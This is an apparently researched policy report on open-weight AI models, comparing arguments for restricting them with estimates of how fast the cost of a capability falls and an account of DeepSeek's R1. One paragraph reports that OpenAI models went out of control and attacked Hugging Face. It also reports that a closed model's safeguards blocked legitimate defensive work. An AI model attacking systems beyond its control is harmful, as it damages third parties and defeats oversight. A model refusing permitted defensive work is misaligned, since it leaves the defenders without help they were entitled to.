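Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Programmers have long used automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail. These tools find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they admit that earlier changes were painful. When malicious software first spread over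 the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

Fuzzers find faults, though, and a skilled person still has to turn a fault into an attack. A model that does both would help unskilled criminals in a way that fuzzers can't, so the history of fuzzers is only a partial guide to its effects.

In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would target the steps an attacker must take after getting advice from AI, which still require materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep track of dangerous substances and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly expects AI security to look more like fraud prevention, with constant monitoring and repair, than like nuclear nonproliferation.

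### Does AI need extraordinary rules?

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI has so far changed employment slowly. He is more worried about misuse, because AI models can develop abilities that their makers didn't foresee, and these could become dangerous in many fields. He concludes that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous, but he doesn't specify the rules.

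In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs of an extraordinary intervention. It acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it limits the freedom of people who wouldn't do the harm themselves, and it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance by emergency order. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. A ban on releasing the weights of an expert virologist model would have the first two, but not the third if a legislature passed it.

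Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that such powers would grow and never end, since AI won't be the last digital technology that criminals can use. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether every new model would need approval or researchers would need permission to move abroad.

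Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer. They set their threshold at models with the skill of an expert virologist, and they prefer legal liability to a licensing system because most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up with the best safeguards. But someone would still have to test each powerful open-weight model before release to find out whether it reached that threshold.

Thompson's concern about surprises remains a problem for anyone who wants to wait for demonstrated harm. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would pause AI development if an experiment found that an AI model could talk randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox. He said he hoped testing would give earlier warning, and he would rather tighten the checks on DNA orders and customers. When she pressed him, he said some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and the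 pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause would do that only if open-weight models were well behind the frontier.

Cotra replied that people might then wish they had restricted open-weight models earlier. Narayanan saw some value in having that option but thought the drawbacks too great on present evidence. He said governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed action against speculative risks. His condition for a pause has also become hard to meet. If open-weight models are only about four months behind those of the leading companies, a pause at those companies would keep the capability from attackers for about four months, unless the open-weight developers stopped too.

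### The industry's case for open weights

Technology companies argue more directly for open release, saying that defenders need the models. After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter opposing such restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the text and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

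Much of the letter is about economics. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories admit that nobody can recall a model after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still think openness may be safer, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need something comparable, and because many outside researchers can find and fix an open model's faults. A closed model may be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, which is more dangerous if everyone relies on the same few models.

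An incident that month supports part of this argument. OpenAI models that had gone out of control launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't identify their work as defensive. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack.

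In this case the safeguards on a closed model hindered the defender, Hugging Face, and the attacking models came from a company that mainly sells closed models. A ban on open release would have made things worse. But Hugging Face could have managed without open weights if Anthropic had vetted it in advance and given it a version with fewer restrictions. The incident therefore supports getting capable models to defenders, which only sometimes requires giving them to everyone.

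Both sides also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter after its launch, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer to decline. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free competitors threaten its business.

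Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights, and described models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also thought it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, since doing so would be unlikely to affect terrorists. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

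Amodei rejected the signatories' assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take several years at best. The letter's security argument is about cyberattacks and doesn't mention biology, so each side's case is strongest for the type of attack that the other discusses least. Amodei wants tests to settle the question for each model. If models that failed couldn't be released, his proposal would come close to the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues want, though the evidence would be gathered separately for each model.

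### What the time is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues value the period when only a few companies have a dangerous capability mainly as a chance to set up controls. They want to keep that capability from terrorists permanently.

Kapoor and Narayanan would use the few months they expect restriction to gain, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But they would start on defences regardless, and Narayanan's immune-system argument implies that holding back weak models has a drawback. The open-weights signatories see even less value in waiting, because a delay also keeps the model from defenders. But they object only to "premature" restrictions and would allow protections against demonstrated harms.

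Their practical advice overlaps with Toner's more than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite DNA screening as a model for AI safeguards, while Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan want more DNA screening. All want AI models' capabilities tested. Hendrycks and colleagues would give vetted virologists fuller access, as would supporters of managed access. Kapoor and Narayanan share Toner's doubts about using chip export controls against terrorists.

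They would disagree about what to do if a company were about to publish an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid the release permanently. Toner would delay it while governments improved their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan might accept a short delay, but they would put most of their effort into controlling materials and equipment, since they would expect a similar model from somebody else within months.

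### The facts that would decide it

Much of this disagreement depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost of a dangerous $100 million model halved each year, it would still be about $3 million after five years, and a government could watch most of the groups able to pay that. If the cost fell tenfold each year, it would be $1,000 after five years. Lasting restriction therefore requires that costs fall slowly or level off while still high.

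A short lag between closed and open-weight models leads supporters of restriction to conclude that governments must act sooner, but it leads Kapoor and Narayanan to conclude that restriction will fail. Toner's plan works best with a lag of a year or more. A lag of a few months strengthens the case for starting early on defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

Governments may be able to lengthen the lag by controlling chips, protecting weights, limiting distillation or reaching an agreement with China. Toner's plan requires these measures to add months, while the plan from Hendrycks and colleagues requires them to keep working for decades. If the measures add only a few weeks, neither plan gains much, and governments are left to decide how to spend money on defences.

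Finally, the choice depends on whether defenders can finish in time. If protection against engineered viruses takes five years and a short delay provides only one, permanent restriction would be attractive despite its drawbacks, provided it was possible. Permanent limits on hacking tools would be hard to justify if water companies could secure their systems within a year. Somebody could therefore reasonably support both a lasting ban on open-weight models with expert virology skills and the open release of models that find software flaws.

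## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A capability gets cheaper for four main reasons. Chips do more computation per dollar, developers find better algorithms and data, later developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), and finished models become cheaper to run. The first two help anyone who trains a model from scratch. Distillation helps only developers with access to a stronger model, while lower running costs help even people who never train a model. Estimates of how fast the overall cost falls range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, largely because researchers measure different parts of the decline.

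### Where the savings come from

Cheaper hardware accounts for a fairly small part of the fall in cost. According to research that Pilz and colleagues cite, the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. *The Price of Progress* uses a nearly identical figure, a 30 per cent yearly fall in the price of a given amount of computation. Chips that work with less precise numbers have brought a further gain of up to tenfold, but designers can reduce precision only a few times before the numbers become too crude.

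Better algorithms have lowered costs more than cheaper chips have. Until 2017 most language models read a text one word at a time, which left many of a developer's chips idle. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, handles all the words of a passage at once, so the same chips could train a much larger model. In image recognition, the combined effect of many algorithmic improvements and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

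Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. This would affect the length of a buffer. Competitors can learn about an algorithm from a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, but a company can keep a carefully filtered dataset to itself, so followers might not get the leader's savings.

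A follower that lacks the leader's data can partly make up for it through distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. Followers also benefit from knowing that a capability is possible, because they don't have to spend money finding out.

Developers have also made finished models cheaper to run. One common method, called mixture of experts, splits a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. *The Price of Progress* compared open-weight models by what they cost to run and found that mixture-of-experts models were often the best value at higher levels of accuracy, while conventional models were cheapest at the lowest. The mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer and to have other improvements, so the design may explain only part of their advantage.

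Competition also lowers prices, even when efficiency doesn't improve. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so sellers of these models can't charge much more than the hardware costs them. *The Price of Progress* therefore uses open-weight prices to separate technical progress from shrinking profits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight figures leaves a fall of about threefold a year from better algorithms. The part due to competition can't continue for long, because it stops once sellers have no profit margin left to cut.

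### From a rate to a waiting time

Suppose the first developer pays *C* to train a model with a dangerous capability, a follower has a budget of *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C/gᵗ*. The follower can afford the model once this equals *B*, which happens after

*T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)*

years.

| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | First cost is 100 times the follower's budget | First cost is 10 times the follower's budget |
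|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 7 months |

The poorer follower in the table has a tenth of the other's money but waits only twice as long. The rate at which the cost falls matters most when it is low. Moving from threefold to tenfold shortens the longer wait by more than two years, while moving from tenfold to fiftyfold shortens it by only another ten months. A government planning its defences would therefore gain most from knowing whether the true rate is nearer threefold or tenfold.

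The wait is shorter if chips get cheaper or the follower's budget grows. Many estimates of *g* include only the fall in the computation that training needs, so they leave out cheaper chips. If *g* is 3 and cheaper chips contribute another factor of 1.4 a year, the wait drops from 4.2 years to 3.2. A budget that doubles every year has the same effect as doubling *g*, and would cut the 4.2 years to 2.6 even without cheaper chips.

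### Estimating the rate for training

One way to measure *g* is to pick an old model and see how much less computation it takes to match it later. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They retrained 15 newer models and found that the best matched AlexNet with 44 times less computation.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on how hard the target is. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so new methods seem to add little. For a hard target, old methods might need an enormous amount of computation, so nearly all the progress is attributed to the new ones. The same is presumably true of dangerous capabilities, so no single rate will fit them all.

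*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given error fell about threefold a year. It starts from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from, then counts both for more each year. A model with *N* parameters in year *Y* counts as having *N* × *e*^(*a*(*Y* − *Y₀*)) parameters, where *Y₀* is a reference year and *a* is the speed of improvement, and data is treated in the same way. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem, which have since become much more important.

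*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that all imply the computation needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months: one from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI's estimate is about training models and the one from *The Price of Progress* is about running them.

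In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) produced the sixfold estimate that Epoch AI now uses. Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long-term progress hard to track. Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get about half the marks, and the further its capability is above that difficulty, the closer it should get to full marks. The scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

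They then assumed that

*capability = k ln(F) + b*

where *F* is the computation that went into training, *k* is how much capability extra computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by *Δb* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *e*^(*Δb/k*). Among the best models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* came out at 0.168, which gives a factor of about six.

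The weak point is the estimate of *k*. Measuring it requires models that differ in size but share the same training recipe, and Ho and colleagues had only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The second Llama family implies a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Extra computation seems to have helped less in Llama 3.1, so the method attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range for *k* is 1 to 50. If *k* were 1, better algorithms would never bring a poorer follower any closer, and if it were 50, a follower with a hundredth of the money would wait 14 months.

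They also left out distilled models, because a distilled model's total doesn't include the computation that went into the stronger model. That is sensible for studying how well algorithms work, but someone who wants a dangerous capability doesn't care whether it needs less computation because of a better algorithm or because of copying.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It measures how quickly the training computation needed to reach a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, whatever methods followers use. For each level on an index of ten tests, the author drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training computation. The lines fell by an average of about 60-fold a year between 2023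 and 2025, with more weight given to the levels the author judged most informative. The median line fell 16-fold a year. After considering other research, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The trends behind these averages vary widely. The computation needed to reach one capability level fell twofold a year, while for another it fell almost 30,000-fold, and some trend lines rest on just two record-setting models. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that a few inefficient models had distorted the result. The reader argued that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them would look very efficient. The author reran the analysis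 without them. The median stayed at 16-fold, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim.

Other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests or train on leaked questions, which would make catching up look cheaper than it is. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so some of the cost has moved from training models to running them.

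Even so, the author and the critical reader reached similar views. The reader expected that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, with about a thirteenth of its training computation, and gave an 80 per cent range of roughly a quarter to a sixtieth. Both thought a threefold yearly fall in computation was too low an estimate for developers who are catching up. The length of a buffer depends on these followers, who can distil and imitate existing models, so a fall of about tenfold a year seems a more reasonable assumption. However, none of this evidence comes from dangerous capabilities.

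### What it costs to run a model

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached certain scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI doubted they would last.

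*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a much slower rate, with prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These halving times are for classes of product rather than a fixed level of capability. If this year's economy model is also much better than last year's, the price of last year's capability has fallen faster than the price of the class.

A simple price index, which follows each product from month to month, works badly for AI because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model; they release a better one at a similar price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tries to correct for this, as statisticians do for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, estimated each model's capability from its test scores, and calculated how the price of a fixed amount of capability changed. Between January 2025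 and July 2026, the simple index fell by 7 per cent a year and the adjusted one by about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

A 40 per cent fall is a factor of only 1.7 a year, far below Epoch AI's slowest figure. Much of the difference arises because Zhu's main index describes the whole market, including expensive models that few price-conscious buyers would choose, while Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that was good enough, as an attacker would. But Zhu also calculated the lowest price among models above a certain level of capability, and even that fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The difference in period must explain some of the remaining gap, since Epoch AI's figures cover earlier years, when prices may have had further to fall.

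Zhu's results also depend on which tests go into the capability scale. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones show signs that developers had trained on the questions. Leaving out those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it reduces the estimated yearly fall in price to about 30 per cent, and the data are then also consistent with no fall. A scale can rank models correctly and still misjudge how much better one is than another, and the estimated fall in price depends on the size of those differences.

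The prices didn't fall smoothly either. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. Prices showed no clear fall from January to July 2026. The formula above spreads such drops evenly over the years, so defenders who rely on it could see almost no change for six months and then lose a year of preparation time in a day.

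### Price per token and price per task

A fall in the price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and models that reason before answering can use many. In an example from *The Price of Progress*, tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many, so it costs ten times what the original answer did before the price fell. On the three tests the paper examined, the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

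Its estimate of how fast prices fall at a fixed level of performance is therefore based on the cost of running a whole test. The researchers calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the prices on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They think their figures are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted the extra tokens, looked at a later period and included many more models.

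Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This points to shorter buffers for dangerous new capabilities, which will usually be near the top of the range. The evidence is weakest for programming, the closest of the three subjects to hacking. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, had only 13 data points, which are too few to be confident that the price fell.

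Costs fell faster in a separate measurement of programming tasks. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* compares scores and costs on two tests, one of which, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per attempt on WeirdML. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, later got the same score for about $0.0014, a 430-fold reduction, or nearly nine halvings.

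After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that the price per task had fallen. But the token counts came from a single round of measurement in mid-2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too. Zhu contrasts this result with Luke Emberson and David Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall since 2023, but says the new data can't be used to test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

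The estimates imply very different waits for a hundredfold fall in price:

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Cost of a given programming score | 64-fold | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at GPT-4's level in science | 40-fold | 1.2 years |
| Emberson and Roodman, as Zhu reports | Cost of completing a task | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
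| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given test score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

The estimates that track the cheapest way to finish a task are the most relevant to judging when an attacker could afford a capability. They suggest that the cost falls a hundredfold in one to three years. There was no clear fall in the first half of 2026, and if that continues, the wait will be longer.

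### Paying to see a capability early

A rich developer can demonstrate a capability well before it is cheap by letting a model reason for much longer or try many times. In December 2024 OpenAI did this on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *The Price of Progress* reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on the high-effort version of its o3 model, which achieved a breakthrough score. The solutions themselves were not worth that much, but they showed that a machine could solve such puzzles.

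Demonstrating a capability with more expensive computation can start an adaptation buffer earlier. On the AIME test, a model that cost $0.10 to run reached about the same score as one that had cost $1.00 roughly three months before. A tester willing to pay ten times as much would therefore have seen that performance about three months earlier. A government could get this early warning by testing current models for dangerous skills with far more computation than an ordinary user would buy.

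How much advance warning heavy spending gives depends on the skill. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending, and models below a fixed price had almost stopped improving. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose only 12 to 14 per cent faster than scores adjusted for cost. Cheap models made most of that progress too, so heavy spending would have given less warning.

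A high price per task is also weak protection if attackers can already use the model. A price of $3,000, though high for a puzzle, is very low for the one piece of advice a terrorist group needs to make a virus. The MIRI analysis and the critical reader agreed that, at today's prices, the cost of running a model would hardly matter for a catastrophic task. Cost matters more for crimes that depend on volume. A fraudster trying to deceive a million people has to pay for a million conversations, and each fall in price makes more of them worthwhile.

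### When followers don't need to train

The formula for *T* describes a follower who trains a model alone, and in one respect it understates how hard that is. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large model takes skilled engineers as well as computation, so a group that can pay for the chips may still fail. The group must also budget for the failed training runs that come before a successful one.

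The formula is wrong by much more in the other direction, overestimating the wait, once somebody publishes a model's weights. Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, an attacker has $100,000, and the cost falls sixfold a year. The formula gives the attacker a wait of almost four years. Now suppose a company with $20 million for a training run wants the same capability for commercial reasons. It can afford to train a model with that capability after about 11 months, and if it publishes the weights immediately, the attacker's wait ends then too.

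So the wait usually depends on the budget of the best-funded developer willing to publish its model. The attacker only has to pay for running the model, and perhaps for some further training to remove its refusals. Even at the threefold rate, the company could reach the capability in about 18 months, while this attacker would have to wait more than six years to train a model alone.

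## What DeepSeek showed about catching up cheaply

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It solved contest problems in mathematics and programming far better than earlier models, but OpenAI did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a conventional model called V3 that December. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched the latest version of o1 in mathematics, and published the weights.

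DeepSeek caught up with a new frontier capability within months, apparently for a few million dollars, and then gave it away. If the capability had been dangerous, its adaptation buffer would have ended with that release. DeepSeek also published its methods and computing costs, so outsiders can examine how cheap the catch-up was.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Most of the computation went into V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

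R1 started from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial experiment, R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek trained the base model with reinforcement learning and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the behaviour that succeeds more likely. A program could check the answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests.

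For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the program gave each one a reward, *r*. DeepSeek then scored every answer against the others in its group:

*A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their scores on the AIME mathematics competition didn't improve meaningfully.

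R1-Zero started from V3's base model, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to write longer answers and check its own work, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and about 800,000 more later. Most of the later examples were correct solutions that an intermediate version of the model had written. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

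### Where R1 matched o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME and o1 scored 79.2. The two were also close on MATH-500, another set of competition problems (97.3 per cent for R1 and 96.4 for o1), and in Codeforces programming contests (ratings of 2,029 and 2,061). R1 scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (71.5 per cent against 75.7), and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0).

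DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested their models under different conditions. Leaked questions could also have inflated the scores. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions from its training data, but admits that reworded versions may have remained. AIME 2025 is a better check because its questions came out after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 12 for o1 and only 3.3 for V3, so its skill at mathematics was mostly real.

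### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chip. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips. The figure excludes salaries and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states, earlier research and test runs.

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated that training a model of V3's size on the amount of text DeepSeek reported should take about 2.5 million hours. Anyone can confirm the size by downloading the model, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's report for the amount of text.

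The $5.6 million covers V3's final training, though people often quote it as the cost of R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, refers readers to a supplement for the cost of R1's additional training. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as $294,000, again at $2 an hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 itself, and $10,000 for creating training examples. This total leaves out trial runs on a smaller model and assumes that the developer already has V3. Adding it to the $5.6 million gives about $5.9 million for the final training of V3 and R1.

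DeepSeek's $6 million was the cost of one training run, while the billions it is often compared with are the budgets of entire American companies. DeepSeek as a whole spent far more than $6 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. V3's final training run would have used about 4 per cent of them. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips, so DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

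DeepSeek also charged customers much less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1, but R1 used many tokens per answer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's conventional GPT-4o used 711 tokens in total. R1 solved 62 per cent of the problems and GPT-4o solved 25 per cent.

### A break in the trend?

Many people took R1 as proof that the economics of AI had changed. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors reasoned that if a little-known company could match the leaders for $6 million, the leaders might not need so many chips.

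Amodei replied that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 was about as cheap as the usual fall in costs would predict. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 7 to 10 months older and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He put the usual fall at about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so V3 could have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet without breaking the trend.

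Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is well within Amodei's range. If it was $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and slightly ahead of the trend. His estimate of how much worse V3 was is also open to dispute, because the gap depends on the task. V3 scored 39 per cent on AIME, compared with 16 for a later version of Sonnet, but on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, V3 scored 42 per cent and that version of Sonnet scored 51.

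V3 looks much more unusual when compared with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, on better chips, for a model that performed no better than V3. DeepSeek needed about an eleventh of the chip time only five months later, whereas a fourfold yearly fall would have saved less than half over that time. But Llama may have been unusually inefficient, a possibility raised in the debate over estimates of falling training costs. Amodei's comparison is probably fairer to the best American developers, although nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

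Amodei also had a stake in the answer, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Many people thought DeepSeek had shown that such controls were useless, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. But Amodei's argument about cost doesn't depend on his view of export controls, and later evidence supports part of that argument.

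He thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce from V3, and DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, which supports his guess.

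The ARC Prize team considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. R1-Zero matters for buffers because it learned to reason without examples from people or from a stronger reasoning model. A leader therefore can't stop followers from using this method by hiding its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. However, R1-Zero wasn't entirely independent of OpenAI, because its base model, V3-Base, had learned from web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

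### Smaller and cheaper copies

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. It scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o, but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9.

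Copying R1 also worked better than repeating its training on a smaller scale. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47 per cent on AIME. A model of the same size scored 72.6 per cent just by learning from R1's examples. Once somebody has published a strong reasoning model, later developers can skip the most difficult part of the work.

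Academic groups made reasoning models for even less. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, announced its model Sky-T1 shortly before R1 came out. According to the title of NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), readers can train their own o1-preview for under $450. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 examples, largely from QwQ, an earlier open-weight reasoning model by Qwen's developers. Training took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*.

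In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each, and selected only 1,000 difficult and varied examples for training. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven hours of chip time. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $14, excluding the cost of producing the 59,029 solutions. Nearly half of the 1,000 chosen solutions were wrong, which suggests that the model was mostly learning how to set out its reasoning.

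The table gives scores in per cent, as Muennighoff and colleagues report them.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
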